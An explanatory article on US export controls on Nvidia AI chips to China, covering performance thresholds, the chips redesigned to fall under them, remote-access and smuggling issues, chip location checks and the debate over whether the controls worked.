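A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 148 trillion, so its TPP is about 2,400. The 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, which covered the H100 but not the H20.

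Using 8-bit numbers gives nearly the same result, because these chips perform about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Some datasheets also quote a speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip many zeros, but the rule uses the lower speed.

If the rule limited only each chip's speed, a buyer could combine many small chips into an equally powerful system. BIS therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A 200 mm² chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 8, above the limit of 5.92 for chips of that speed. An 800 mm² chip with the same TPP has a density of only 2, so the rule doesn't cover it.

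A second tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both limits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### The rules and the redesigned chips

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
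| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The link limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, left their processing speed unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

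Slower links matter most when many chips train one model together, because the chips constantly exchange results. But engineers can reorganise the work to reduce these exchanges. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which would have taken about 57 days. BIS had already concluded in 2023 that chips outside its first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That October, it removed the link-speed limit from the rule, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

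Nvidia responded with the H20. This time it had to cut processing speed, but it could restore the fast links and give the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100 had.

#### Why the H20 was still useful

*Memory bandwidth* is how fast a chip can read data from its memory. When a language model generates text, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters for each new token. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, that is about 70 gigabytes per token. Serving one user at a time, the H20, which can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, could generate at most about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 48 for the H100.

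Each token also takes about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens. Its processor would therefore be idle most of the time, waiting for memory, so a faster processor wouldn't help this user.

The H100 does better when it serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. In this simplified example, the H20's processor becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at nearly 300. The H100 is also much faster at training and processing long prompts. So the 2023 threshold restricted training, but it measured the wrong property for some uses of trained models.

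### The reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 threshold had not counted memory bandwidth or link speed.

The US government changed course within three months. Nvidia said in July that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

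In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but some chips in Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, are well over them.

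The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to customers in the US.
- Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders.
- An independent laboratory in the US tests a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places.

These conditions make a special chip for China much less attractive. The policy covers only products that were already on sale in the US and caps exports to China at half of American sales, so a chip with no American sales could not be exported under it. The cap can still allow a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, with the same total TPP as 3.3 million H20s.

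Congress may limit further changes by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) predicts that the act will pass by the end of the year.

### Chips bought before a rule

Export rules don't remove chips from data centres that already have them. A Chinese company that bought H800s before the 2023 rule can keep using them, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s more than a year after the rule came out. This is a form of grandfathering, though it exists more because the US has limited power in China than because it decided to be fair to existing owners.

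Advance notice of export controls increases the installed stock of chips. When some companies asked BIS for more time before its rules took effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and chipmaking.

Nobody outside the companies has an exact count, but sales figures show the rough scale. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in early 2025, which would be about 300,000 to 380,000 chips at a reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each.

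A stock of old chips becomes less competitive as better chips come out, since newer ones do the same work with less electricity. But it is still enough to train or run many useful models. Export controls therefore work slowly, and their effect depends on how fast the owner needs to expand.

### Remote use through foreign data centres

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipments may not apply. BIS described this practice in its 2023 rule and asked cloud companies for advice, but introduced a general limit only three years later.

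At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to New York Times reporting cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with China's Alibaba as its main committed customer.

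The new limit took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. That is the processing performance of about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that are linked to work as one, and it also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips.

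DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. But 760 similar chips, if they worked equally well, could do the same training in about five months instead of two. A developer might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. It is hard to train one model this way, but easier to serve many users, because each data centre can run its own copy.

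Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes Singapore's government as saying it doesn't condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws.

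The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the limit as bringing remote use into line with physical shipments. But a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer, or a government can order it to, while nobody in Washington can switch off a chip in Shanghai. If Chinese companies are going to use American chips anyway, renting them out leaves the US with more control than selling them.

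### Smuggling

In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC News report, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The charges are allegations, but the amount suggests how large prosecutors think a single case can be.

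Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

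Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, which US authorities are investigating. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of a US investigation into the company in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

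Huang (2026) says in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also says that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia often sells to server makers and other intermediaries, so it has limited control over where its chips end up. But it has more information about its customers than most governments do, and senators doubted that it had looked hard enough.

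Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours stricter controls, wrote after the hearing that the number of diverted chips was still unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 940,000 H20s. Given this range, smuggling could have been either a minor source of advanced chips for China or one of its main ones.

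McGuire also points out that Chinese companies can obtain AI chips without smuggling, because US rules don't prohibit sales to them inside the United States. An American affiliate of a Chinese server maker can therefore buy the chips without a licence, but would still need one to send them to China.

### Chinese-made chips

The export-control threshold doesn't restrict chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, more than the BIS maximum, so any estimate of China's production is uncertain.

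Some Chinese chips contain processor pieces made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than 2 million of these pieces from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's leading chip uses two pieces, so they could supply up to a million chips. Counting finished Huawei chips would therefore overstate what Chinese factories can make without foreign help.

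The US has tried to limit chip production in China by restricting what suppliers can sell to Chinese chipmakers. It began restricting chipmaking machines in 2022, and a December 2024 rule added controls on *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The H20, which came with this memory attached, could still be sold without a licence until April 2025. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese shell companies to order AI chips from TSMC and Samsung.

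### Checking where a chip is

A location check would help a manufacturer or government find out whether a chip is still where its buyer promised to keep it. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

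Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres from it, so it can't be in China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else.

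#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind or alternatives to them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, reasonably points out that owners who expect an inspection can hide the fact that chips are missing.

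The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him it was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Three companies that support the bill develop location technology, so they would gain from it.

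The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. It was one of three chip bills senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on the day of the hearing.

#### Hardware already sold

The requirement would do little about chips already in China. It covers exports and transfers, so it could apply to an older chip if its owner in Singapore resold it, but not to one that stays in a data centre in Shenzhen. Nvidia couldn't add new hardware to either chip.

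Software could extend checks to some older chips. Huang said Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence tool helps to detect smuggling. Smugglers have no reason to install such software, but honest owners might, particularly if Nvidia made it a condition of support. Investigators could then concentrate on chips that never report. A missing report would be weak evidence of smuggling, because some military and corporate data centres stay off the internet for legitimate reasons.

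Location checks also have no effect on remote use. A chip in Malaysia passes the check even if all of its users are in China, so governments would still need to know who the data centre's customers are.

### Whether the controls have worked

One view is that the controls slowed China down. Chinese companies bought chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, rented others abroad and, according to US prosecutors, obtained some illegally. They would have had little reason to accept the extra cost and risk if they could have freely bought the best chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. China's best open-weight models still trail the leading American models by months, though a shortage of chips is only one possible reason.

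The other view is that the controls mostly redirected demand. Nvidia had a legal product for China within months of each of the first two rules, and the H800 was good enough to train a leading model. Later restrictions helped Huawei win customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. After the 2022 rule, one member of Congress relayed the concern that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argues that the US benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. He also has a commercial interest in looser controls. In 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

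China's government was supporting domestic chipmakers years before the US export controls began in 2022, so the controls can't account for all of those companies' growth. It also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip when the US allowed Nvidia to sell it. Some of the fall in Nvidia's sales in China was therefore due to Chinese policy, and lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

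The two views partly concern different periods. A shortage can hold back Chinese developers for several years while giving Huawei the customers and income to become a stronger competitor later. The evidence for a shortage is fairly good, especially for the period after October 2023, when the rules began to restrict processing speed effectively. It is much harder to tell how far the controls sped up Chinese production, because Huawei would also have grown without them and its output figures are unreliable.
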